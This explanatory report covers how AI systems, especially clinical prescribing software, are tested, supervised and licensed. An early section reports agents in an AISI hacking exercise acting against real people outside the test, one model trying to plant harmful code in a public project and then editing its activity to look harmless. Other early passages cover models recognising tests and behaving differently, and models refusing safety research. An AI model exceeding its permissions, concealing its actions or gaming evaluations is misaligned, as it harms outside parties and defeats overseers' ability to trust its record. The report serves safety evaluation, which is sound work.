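In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which came from tests. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so a model that guessed would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model did best within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

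Larger models also seem to be better at detecting tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models studied could be used to tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

A model may recognise a test when asked without thinking about it unprompted, and doing either doesn't prove that it behaves differently. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers strengthened or suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Recognising a test might make a model behave better because it thinks someone is checking, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

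In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that agents in one of its tests had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations outside it. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise that staff ran 122 times with several models. Agents took 19 such actions across ten of the runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI could not tell how far the model had believed that everything was part of the exercise.

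That belief would be a partial excuse. But AISI also reports that when someone publicly challenged the proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which suggests it could tell how people would see the attack.

Asking a model whether such an attack is acceptable would be a poor test of its conduct, because the model could give the right answer and still attack when that helped it finish a task. Written exams for medical residents have the same limit, since a resident could answer correctly and act differently in practice. To test an AI system's conduct, the examiner has to give it a task in which misconduct would help it succeed, and watch what it does.

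Even then, a newer model that misbehaved less often in the same task might have become better behaved, better at noticing that it was being tested, or both. The July incident also happened under unusual conditions. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters, and some of the tasks contained mistakes that made them harder than intended, so the incident cannot show how often an ordinary product would act this way.

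One fix is to make tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research in a setting designed to resemble their use as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, though two of the models often refused to help with the research. Examiners can also use Li and colleagues' method to find the tests that models most easily recognise as tests, then improve or discard them.

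For routine work, medical regulators have a simpler option called shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real cases while staff record its outputs but do not act on them. The requests contain no clue that the system is being tested, unless its instructions reveal it. But a real queue of prescription renewals will rarely include an unfamiliar emergency or a case that might lead the system to cheat. Examiners still have to stage those cases, and a capable model may recognise that they are staged.

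### What users obtain

Even a model that behaves exactly as it did in testing may not help the people who use it. In a trial led by the University of Oxford, 1,298 members of the public worked through descriptions of medical problems, some with a chatbot and others by whatever means they liked, such as an internet search. The descriptions covered ten conditions, and the chatbots ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%, as Hua and colleagues report.

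Chatbot users did a little better at choosing what to do. About 44% picked the right action, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. But people without a chatbot did just as well (Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026)). A regulator that relied on the models' own score would have approved a product that did not measurably help its users.

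According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, participants often failed to give the chatbot all the relevant facts, and some misunderstood or ignored its advice. The participants were pretending to be ill. Real patients know their own symptoms better and have more reason to pay attention, though they may be too unwell to type much.

The trial appeared in February 2026, but its models were already old, and nobody seems to have repeated it with current ones. The closest match is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, a trial with 6,360 participants that finished in July 2025 and has apparently not reported results. Better models may have narrowed the gap by asking more questions, but those that Hua and colleagues tried in July 2026 often gave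 advice before asking any. When the researchers instructed the same models to ask a few key questions before advising, none of the 12 conversations began with home-care advice, so the problem is partly how developers set the models up.

A much larger experiment, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), supports this repair. It randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to one of five versions of a chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, while the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Among users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate. The model was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was far from Google's best by the time the study ended, so the improvement came from the interview, not a stronger model.

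The researchers, who work for Google, also gave clinicians transcripts of 517 conversations. The chatbot's five suggestions included the right diagnosis significantly more often than the clinicians' did, though clinicians would presumably do better if they could question and examine the patient. Including the right diagnosis among five is also easier than listing every plausible one, which may be why the Boston researchers were more pessimistic about models' lists. Breda and colleagues measured what the chatbot concluded, whereas the Oxford trial measured what the user concluded, which is closer to what matters when no doctor is involved. Even if a chatbot interviews the user well, the user still has to understand its answer and act on it.

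Trained users can benefit a great deal from a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students, in which those with a model chose the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time and those without one 32.4% of the time. In one case of a rare disease, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did. The students knew what information a diagnosis requires and could judge the model's answers, which may explain much of the difference from the Oxford result.

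People who do better with an AI system's help may still do worse than the system alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people with AI generally did better than people without it but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Where the AI was stronger, adding a person lowered performance by about half a standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. Where the person was stronger, the two together did better than either alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar pattern in two randomised trials, in which AI improved doctors' performance on test cases, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

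A regulator therefore has to test the arrangement it intends to authorize. If patients will use the software on their own, the test should involve members of the public, and if a doctor will approve each decision, it should involve doctors with a normal workload. A high score for the software tested by itself doesn't show how well either arrangement will work.

The most demanding way to fix this problem is to run a trial that follows real patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports such a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients, about half of them with help from a language model. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment, the estimate favoured the AI, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Reviewers found no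 sign that the AI had caused serious harm.

This is useful evidence of safety, but the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. A trial would need about 35,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.6%, and more if it assigned whole clinics or clinicians instead of individual patients. The developer might replace the software several times before such a trial ended. A regulator that needs an answer sooner can measure what users decide, as the Oxford researchers did, but a right decision does not always lead to a good outcome.

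## Licensing clinical AI by examination and supervised cases

Regulators could license clinical AI in stages, as states license doctors, with an examination followed by a period of supervised work. This would be quicker than a large trial. In 2026 the FDA outlined what such an examination might contain, while Utah was already running a supervised period with real patients.

### From doctors to software

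Eric Bressman, who likened Utah's first prescribing program to a medical licence, published a licensing proposal with colleagues in 2025. Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel published another in JAMA in 2026, and the FDA cites it, according to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Under such proposals, software would pass an examination and then treat a set number of patients under supervision before receiving a licence for a limited range of work. The licensing authority could later withdraw the licence or decline to renew it.

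Perrone reports that Bressman and other experts want AI prescribing to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors, though they don't oppose it. In an article quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Bressman writes that medicine adopted common standards "to protect patients from uneven training and unproven practitioners". He thinks AI now needs them for the same reason.

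A limited licence suits software very well, because a developer can remove a forbidden drug from the software's list, whereas a state has to rely on a doctor to obey the restriction. Renewal is also easier, since software can resit an examination overnight. The examination has to cover more than a doctor's does, because a model that answers exam questions well may still fail to ask patients for important facts.

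The supervised period needs the most rethinking. Supervised cases both train and test a resident, but they can only test a model with fixed weights. The number of cases should therefore depend on the failure rate the regulator will tolerate, not on how many a human trainee needs.

Discipline is the hardest part of medical licensing to apply to AI. A doctor who might lose her livelihood has a reason to be careful, but suspending software pressures only the company behind it. Suspension would still protect patients, because it would take every copy out of use at once.

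Some medical organisations oppose letting software work without a clinician. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for June record that the Federation of State Medical Boards treats AI as a tool to assist clinicians and has written no rules for AI that works autonomously. The Utah Medical Association told the same meeting that AI should not replace care. If a licensed doctor makes every decision, the software needs no licence. But a doctor who has to review hundreds of recommendations a day may end up approving nearly all of them, and her patients would then depend on software that nobody had examined for the job.

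### The FDA's outline of an examination

The FDA asks 26 questions in its discussion paper and invited answers until October 19, 2026. Covington warns that formal policy may be months or years away, because a similar FDA paper on AI devices in 2019 led to key guidance only years later. The paper also doesn't settle which clinical software counts as a medical device, or how its risk framework relates to the FDA's three existing device classes.

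The framework has two scales. The first, independence, has four steps: giving information without directing anyone, telling someone what to do, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The second is the harm a wrong output could cause.

In FDA examples listed by Innolitics, advice on treating poison ivy with hydrocortisone ranks low and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, although the software only gives information in both cases. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction would not lower its rank. The FDA would also judge a conversation by where it is likely to lead, since a chat that begins with general information can end with an instruction.

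A single product can fall in several places on this grid. Doctronic's list of drugs includes both the hay fever tablet cetirizine and the blood thinner apixaban, and a mistaken renewal could have very different results for each. A regulator could therefore authorize the software for some drugs long before others.

For testing before release, the FDA proposes ten elements, from which it would select according to the device's use and risk.

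| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger | Sends patients for urgent care soon enough, but not needlessly |
| Safety | Staying within its task | Resists manipulation without refusing proper requests |
| Safety | Knowing its limits | Admits uncertainty and defers to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Follows current guidelines and catches drug interactions |
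| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Asks follow-up questions and doesn't settle on an answer too early |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Adjusts doses for weight or kidney function |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Explains clearly and doesn't pressure the patient |
| Generalizability | Consistency | Gives the same answer when testers repeat or reword a question |
| Generalizability | Performance across groups | Works as well for patients with different accents, dialects and backgrounds |
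| Agentic conduct | Acting through other software | Notices when a tool fails and waits for a human before an irreversible step |

The list covers several known weaknesses of chatbots, such as advising patients before asking them anything. It also counts needless referrals as failures. But like ICAO's competencies for pilots, these are broad abilities that experts consider important, and nobody has yet shown that a device with high scores on all ten harms fewer patients. The FDA asks for advice on whether the tests are valid.

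It would also call for developers to set the pass marks in advance and to use graders, whether people or language models, that are independent of both the device's maker and the developer of the underlying model. Automatic grading would make very large tests affordable, and Innolitics suggests that people could grade 1,000 results out of 10,000 and use them to train a model to grade the rest. That may work for common errors, but if 1% of the results contain a serious error, the people would find only about ten. Even a grading model that caught all ten could still miss 26% of such errors, by the zero-failure bound.

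### Confirmation in the clinic

Because high scores may not carry over to real use, the FDA describes five ways to confirm them, in order of increasing rigour and contact with patients:

1. Run the device on information from past patients.
2. Use shadow deployment on current cases.
3. Have actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. Follow patients in a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

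The FDA says that some devices might not need the fifth item on the list. That seems reasonable for low-risk functions, but a regulator shouldn't assume that each item replaces the ones before it. For instance, actors can stage a rare emergency, but only real cases show how the device performs with an ordinary week's patients.

A study that compares software with a median clinician also has to be large enough to detect a difference between them, and the FDA asks how developers should choose the size. Suppose expert reviewers would accept 95% of the decisions made by each. The study would need about 1,500 decisions from each to have an 80% chance of showing, at 95% confidence, that the software is at most two percentage points worse. Collecting that many is feasible for prescription renewals but not for a rare disease.

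Innolitics, which planned to comment, favours postponing much of the testing until after release. It has a commercial interest, since it builds tests and prepares FDA applications for AI companies.

### Two hundred and fifty of what?

Utah began with the supervised period and did not require an examination like the FDA's. Clinicians reviewed Doctronic's plans before the launch, but the main performance evidence in the company's proposal was its own study of 500 urgent-care consultations. The software's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. Urgent care differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood pressure drug, so these figures don't show that the software could renew prescriptions safely.

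To renew a prescription, a patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If everything fits its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The software is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

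Published accounts disagree about when doctors stop checking these renewals in advance. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says doctors check the first 250 in each drug class and then a sample of about 10%. Fierce Healthcare also reports a 10% sample in the second phase.

The contract that both sides signed in October 2025 is different. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets these phases, counting patients and not drug classes:

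| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The state later changed the first threshold, which had applied to patients across the whole program. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group. Accounts that mention a 10% sample straight after the first 250 leave out the full review of the next 1,000.

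The change made the review requirement much stricter. The original list has 192 drugs in nine classes. If the new groups match those classes, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last group moves on. The state also removed butalbital (a barbiturate in some headache pills) and flecainide (which treats irregular heartbeats).

The classes are broad, though. One includes both cetirizine, a hay fever drug, and hydroxychloroquine, a lupus drug that can damage the retina and so requires regular eye checks. In principle, 250 correct cetirizine renewals could lead to looser supervision of both.

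### A count and an official's approval

The original agreement requires Doctronic to report what share of requests the software approves, how often doctors agree with it, and how often prescriptions reach the pharmacy, but it sets no pass mark for any of these. The approval rate would be a poor safety standard because software that checks requests less thoroughly approves more of them.

Reaching 250 is not enough by itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must also approve each move from the first phase to the second. The office says that tools in its clinical pilots ordinarily have to reach a set rate of agreement with doctors, and that a tool that misses a benchmark does not advance. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials also promised that Doctronic would have to show "consistent safety" before moving on. Doctronic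 was therefore originally required to reach the count and then win approval based on an official's judgement.

An official using judgement can hold the software back after one very serious mistake, even if doctors agreed with it in the other 249 cases, whereas it would pass under a 95% pass mark. But without a published standard, outsiders can't check the decision, and officials could relax their standards unnoticed as the program grew. A better rule would set a maximum number of serious errors in advance, define "serious", and leave officials free to stop the software for other reasons.

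### The first results

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months, when doctors were still checking every renewal. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. A first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. At least one doctor found 97% appropriate, a figure that includes renewals a second doctor accepted after the first had asked for more information.

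For every 1,000 cases, these percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Doctors' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

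The software was overcautious roughly four times as often as it recommended a renewal that neither doctor accepted. A new system should err in this direction, and according to TechTarget, the state says it isn't rushing to make the software less cautious.

The 97% figure is generous, however, because a second doctor reviewed a renewal only if the first had objected. Suppose each doctor independently missed half of all unsafe renewals. The first would pass half of them and the second would pass half of the rest, so 75% would count as appropriate. A stricter measure would require both doctors to approve each renewal. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic.

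The number of cases was small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites records that journalists obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Doctronic received 2,317 requests from January to September, and the software completed fewer than 600 of them. That is about a quarter, so the 72% figure presumably leaves out requests that ended early, for example because the software couldn't verify the prescription. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, at most two groups of medicines could have reached 250 by the end of September.

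The same records include 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns and that both doctors disagreed with. If the reviewed renewals are the ones the software completed, these 13 make up more than 2% of them. At that rate, software handling 100,000 renewals without supervision would send out more than 2,000 that two doctors would have disagreed with.

Nobody seems to have put ordinary doctors through the same review. Doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, as Doctronic points out in its proposal, and some of their renewals would surely draw objections too. The reviewers also disagreed with one another. When the first wanted more information, the second agreed with the software about two times in three. If the state mixed ordinary doctors' renewals into the queue without telling reviewers which were which, it could learn whether 91% is better or worse than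 normal practice. This would resemble the FDA's comparison with a median clinician.

### How disagreement changes the bound

The bounds for runs with no failures, 1.2% after 250 cases and 0.3% after 1,000, apply to Doctronic only if none of the doctors' disagreements counts as a failure. The table shows the results if some disagreements do count and the five-month percentages hold.

| What counts as a failure | Expected in 250 renewals | Upper bound | Expected in 1,000 renewals | Upper bound |
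|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a kind of error that never occurred | 0 | 1.2% | 0 | 0.3% |
| Neither doctor accepts the renewal | 8 | 6% | 30 | 4% |
| The first doctor doesn't accept it | 23 | 13% | 90 | 11% |

Adding cases lowers the bound much less once some of them are failures. Going from 250 to 1,000 cases without a failure cuts the bound to a quarter, but if 3% of renewals are acceptable to neither doctor, the same increase lowers it only from 6% to 4%. The bound won't fall below 3% unless the software improves, however many cases it handles.

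A disagreement does not necessarily indicate a dangerous mistake. Many of the first doctors' objections were requests for more information, such as a recent laboratory result. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published scale, and it rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk". The company later said the pilot had had no adverse events.

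For serious harm, the top row of the table may be the right one. No harm in 600 renewals would give a bound of 0.5%, or one in 200, and the true number of renewals was smaller, so the bound should be higher. Even that bound is doubtful, because the company has to report only harm it knows about, and a patient who ends up in hospital may not think to report it. More importantly, in the first phase doctors checked renewals before these were sent. As with operations by supervised residents, the absence of harm under those conditions is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. The doctors' objections are better evidence, because they concern the software's decisions before anyone corrected them.

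### The medical board's objection

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the program only after the system was live. In a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years. "Just because something was prescribed before does not mean it's appropriate now," the board's chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press, speaking for himself.

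The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said the program already met the standard of care because a doctor was reviewing every refill. It added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that patients would still have to see a clinician regularly, and that the state could cancel the program at any time. The department also complained that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting.

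The doctors' review was a good reason not to stop the first phase. It did not address the board's worry about the later phases, in which prescriptions go out before a doctor sees them, if a doctor sees them at all.

The two sides also differed over what information the software needs. Nonalgorithmic reports that a critique published in August by Jaiswal and colleagues noted that public documents don't show that the system has access to patients' laboratory results or doctors' notes. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, requires blood tests for safe use. The software asks whether the patient has had the right tests, but a patient may misremember. A reviewing doctor who sees only the patient's answers can't discover the mistake either, so it might never appear among the disagreements between doctor and software.

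The state had considered requiring access to health records, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the advantages against the information that American clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. That comparison is fair if the aim is to match ordinary practice. But a human doctor who lacks a result can call the laboratory, and the first doctors' requests for more information suggest that they sometimes wanted to do so.

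Relations have since improved. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, urged the board to press for strong safeguards, and the board discussed forming a working group with the state. That group now reviews proposals for new pilots. The state has also recruited ten volunteer clinicians to review Doctronic's results independently, and it plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. These changes are sensible because the program's original oversight board had five AI specialists and no doctors.

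### Who could lose a licence

When a doctor renews a drug wrongly, the patient can complain to the doctor's licensing board. Under Doctronic's agreement, a doctor's name still appears on each prescription, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. But under the same agreement, the state will not enforce certain rules on professional conduct against a doctor whose only role was to be the named prescriber. In the later phases, the named doctor may therefore have neither seen the case nor risked their licence.

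The company can be sued, and it carries malpractice insurance. But Jaiswal and colleagues found that its terms of service cap damages, require individual arbitration and disclaim any doctor–patient relationship. The state says its agreements forbid companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm, so a court might have to decide whether such terms are valid. The agreement also excuses the software from the usual duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients, which could make a mistake harder to prove.

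The state's main disciplinary power is to end the agreement, which it can do at any time and for any reason. This is quicker than disciplining a doctor, but it affects every patient who uses the service, including those in rural counties with few doctors. Officials may therefore hesitate to use it for anything less than serious harm.

### First prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah went beyond renewals, though with a different company. Nolla Health's software may issue first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The software examines photographs of the patient's face, asks structured questions and chooses from pre-approved treatments. It can prescribe only creams and other treatments for the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne.

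Doctors approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, they review prescriptions daily after the software issues them, and then they review a weekly sample. This task is harder than renewing a prescription because no doctor has already made the diagnosis, yet the first stage is smaller than the one for renewals. Even with no failures in the first 100 cases, the true failure rate could still be up to 3%.

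Requiring only 100 patients is defensible if the worst likely result is a rash or a wasted month. But acne creams include retinoids, which doctors avoid prescribing during pregnancy, and 100 patients may include few or none who are pregnant. An examiner could test that case on the first day with an actor playing a pregnant patient. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but that figure doesn't show how serious the disagreements were.

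Utah can suspend only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device under federal law and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. The state says its agreements do not affect the FDA's authority. If the FDA decided that such software needed its approval, a company could pass all of Utah's stages and still be unable to sell its product legally.

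## When evidence carries over to a new version or setting

Suppose a prescribing program completes its first 250 supervised renewals without a serious error. Then the company replaces the language model inside it, or a clinic with much older patients starts to use it. How much we can still rely on those 250 cases as evidence of safety depends on what has changed. Safety engineers faced this problem long before AI, because companies often reuse old software in new machines and cite its years of trouble-free service as evidence that it is safe.

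### Proven in use

The international safety standard IEC 61508 allows such a claim under the name "proven in use". Cristal Standards (2026) lists four conditions: the software must have a documented and stable operating history, the old operating environment must match the new one, the design must not have changed significantly during the period, and someone must have recorded, classified and investigated the failures. The automation company Omron explains that if the earlier conditions of use differ in any way, the claim also depends on analysis and testing.

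IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) sets four safety levels, with the fourth the most demanding, and accepts proven-in-use claims for software only at the lowest two. The second level requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating that takes 3 million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a single copy.

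Even a much longer history may not be enough. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, imagine a client with 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system, over three times what the third level would require. They reject the claim that this is enough because the calculation holds only if future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. For example, some software has a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job, and a particular combination of inputs switches that mode on. If the combination never occurred in the old setting but occasionally occurs in the new one, the software will occasionally fail there.

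No two settings have exactly the same inputs, so a regulator who required an exact match could never use evidence from one setting in another. But if a share *f* of the new cases is of a kind missing from the old record, and the rest are as before, the failure rate can rise by at most *f*. An unfamiliar input that makes up one case in 10,000 can therefore add at most 0.01 percentage points. An increase that large would hardly matter to a claim that a program performs only slightly worse than doctors, but it would invalidate a claim of one failure in a million.

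Aviation's software standard, DO-178, similarly lets a manufacturer use "product service history" in place of some of the usual evidence. The history has to cover an unbroken period, so that the manufacturer can't leave out times when the software performed badly. In their *Software Service History Handbook*, written for the FAA, Ferrell and Ferrell (2002) point out that when some users install a patch and others don't, the history has to be divided between the two versions. If 10,000 copies are in use but only ten do work like the proposed job, only those ten count. The standard doesn't specify when a change means the history has to start again from zero. Some statistical models start again after every major change, and others try to adjust for the change.

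In practice, service history is seldom accepted as evidence. Mutuel, Bayle and Aime (2016), in *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience*, found that the current standard still gives no numerical criteria, so each manufacturer has to negotiate with the regulator. They drew decision diagrams from the existing guidance, and most paths led to discarding the history. All three worked for Thales, which makes aircraft electronics and would have benefited from a finding more favourable to service history.

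### A new release every six weeks

Driverless cars gather experience unusually fast, so they are a favourable case for counting each release's experience from zero. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace in the first half of 2026, and gets new software every six weeks. The fleet then drives 24 million miles on each release. On the same streets, human drivers would have about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles.

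If a release has no such crash in its six weeks, its true rate is probably below 3/24, or 0.125 per million miles, well under the human rate. Even with one crash, the upper bound would be 0.20. Deaths are much rarer, so it takes far longer to put a similar bound on their rate.

| What the record has to show | Miles with no such crash | Weeks | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious crashes below the human rate | 14.3 million | 3.6 | 0.6 |
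| Deaths no higher than the human rate | 275 million | 69 | 11.5 |

To collect 275 million miles on one version, the developer would have to freeze its software for 16 months and leave any faults it found unfixed during that time. A regulator that required this would probably make the cars more dangerous.

Showing that a release is as good as the one before is even harder. Waymo has had about 0.011 serious crashes per million miles. If a release doubled that rate, it would average about one serious crash every two six-week periods instead of one every four, and nobody could notice the difference in time. Crashes with any injury are more useful, because at Waymo's average rate there would be about 16 per release. A jump to 32 would stand out, but a rise to 20 could easily be chance.

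The public also rides with a new version for three and a half weeks before its own record can show that it is safer than human drivers. Crash counts miss some faults, such as the one in the August 2025 release that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses.

Medical software usually gathers cases far more slowly. Doctronic's program completed fewer than 600 renewals in its first nine months. If the company had issued a new version every three months, the average version would have handled fewer than 200, and Utah's count of 250 would have mixed results from more than one version.

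### Changes made by the supplier

Waymo knows when its software changes, but a medical device maker may not. Many medical products are built on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trains and may update on its own schedule. In its discussion paper, the FDA asks how a device maker should detect and evaluate such updates. It is considering responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's own files to FDA permission before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

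A product can change even if its model stays the same. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) also mentions changes to the prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and user interface. Changing one sentence in the prompt could alter how readily a program refers patients to a doctor. When judging whether evidence carries over, the "version" therefore has to include all of these components as well as the model.

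Current rules depend on someone knowing that a change has occurred. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the rules require a manufacturer to re-verify a released device when its design changes, but the performance of generative AI may drift without any distinct modification. If its supplier doesn't report a change, the manufacturer has no reason to retest.

The maker can use the contract to require the supplier to give notice of changes, or pay to stay on a fixed version, though suppliers eventually retire old models. It can also check for changes itself by repeating a standard test every night, as the consultancy Innolitics proposed in 2024. This is cheap and would catch a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% by the next morning. It would miss new faults the test doesn't cover, so it works better as an alarm than as proof that nothing has changed. The FDA has also suggested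 that suppliers could voluntarily file confidential information with it, including commitments to announce updates, but suppliers have little incentive to do so.

Since December 2022, the FDA has had explicit legal authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device, which lets the maker carry out foreseen changes later without a new application. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. A plan for a prescribing program might allow a new model if it did at least as well as the original on 2,000 stored renewals, both overall and on those for patients over 75. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that some modifications would still require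 a new submission.

*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that only 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized by the FDA from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans. The plans may suit generative AI even less, because its changes are hard to specify in advance, as Hall Render observes. A maker can't describe a model that its supplier hasn't trained yet, but it can specify the test that any new model must pass. The FDA is considering a similar approach, the law firm WSGR reports, in which a device's original competency assessment would serve as a baseline and the maker would repeat it on a schedule and after events such as a change of model.

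If each new version may score up to two percentage points below the previous one, ten updates could take a program from 95% to 75% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally examined prevents this. The FDA has a rule of this kind for makers who seek clearance by showing that a new device is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

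### New places and new patients

Software can also fail because its surroundings change. The European rocket Ariane 5 reused a function from Ariane 4 that aligned its navigation platform and kept running for 50 seconds. Ariane 5 no longer used the launch sequence that required this. On its first flight, in 1996, the function produced an error that shut down the backup computer and then caused the main one to output wrong data, and the rocket destroyed itself. Ferrell and Ferrell conclude that studying the new rocket's operations could have revealed the fault before the flight.

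A medical program's overall error rate can differ between clinics even if its error rate for each type of patient stays the same. Suppose it makes mistakes in 0.5% of prescription renewals for patients on few drugs and 5% for patients on many. In a clinic where one patient in ten takes many drugs, its overall error rate is 0.95%. In a clinic where six in ten do, the rate is 3.2%. To predict the second clinic's rate from its mix of patients, a regulator needs the error rate for each group, not just the first clinic's overall rate.

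A program's accuracy can differ greatly between hospitals. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of a widely used program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't, so guessing would get 0.5. Epic, the health records company that makes the program, had reported results of 0.76 to 0.83 from other hospitals. In Michigan the result was 0.63, and the program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis at the alert threshold the hospital used. Part of the gap may be because the researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic. But a hospital that had relied on the published results would have expected far more warnings than it got. The FDA now recommends that test data generally come from several sites other than those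 that supplied the training data.

If only a small share of the cases are new, the earlier record can still limit how high the overall error rate could be. Suppose a program's record indicates that its error rate is below 0.3%, and it moves to an otherwise similar clinic where 2% of patients write in a language it has never handled. Even if it gets every one of those cases wrong, its overall error rate will stay below about 2.3%. Those patients could still face a much higher error rate than the others, so the regulator could authorize the program for everyone else and test the new language separately.

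Aviation licenses people in much the same way. An American pilot with 1,500 hours of flying still needs a type rating, a qualification for one type of aircraft, before she can command a jet of that type. She keeps her certificate and doesn't have to prove again that she can navigate or talk to air traffic control, but she has to show that she can fly this aircraft. To carry passengers, she must also have made three take-offs and three landings in that type in the past 90 days.

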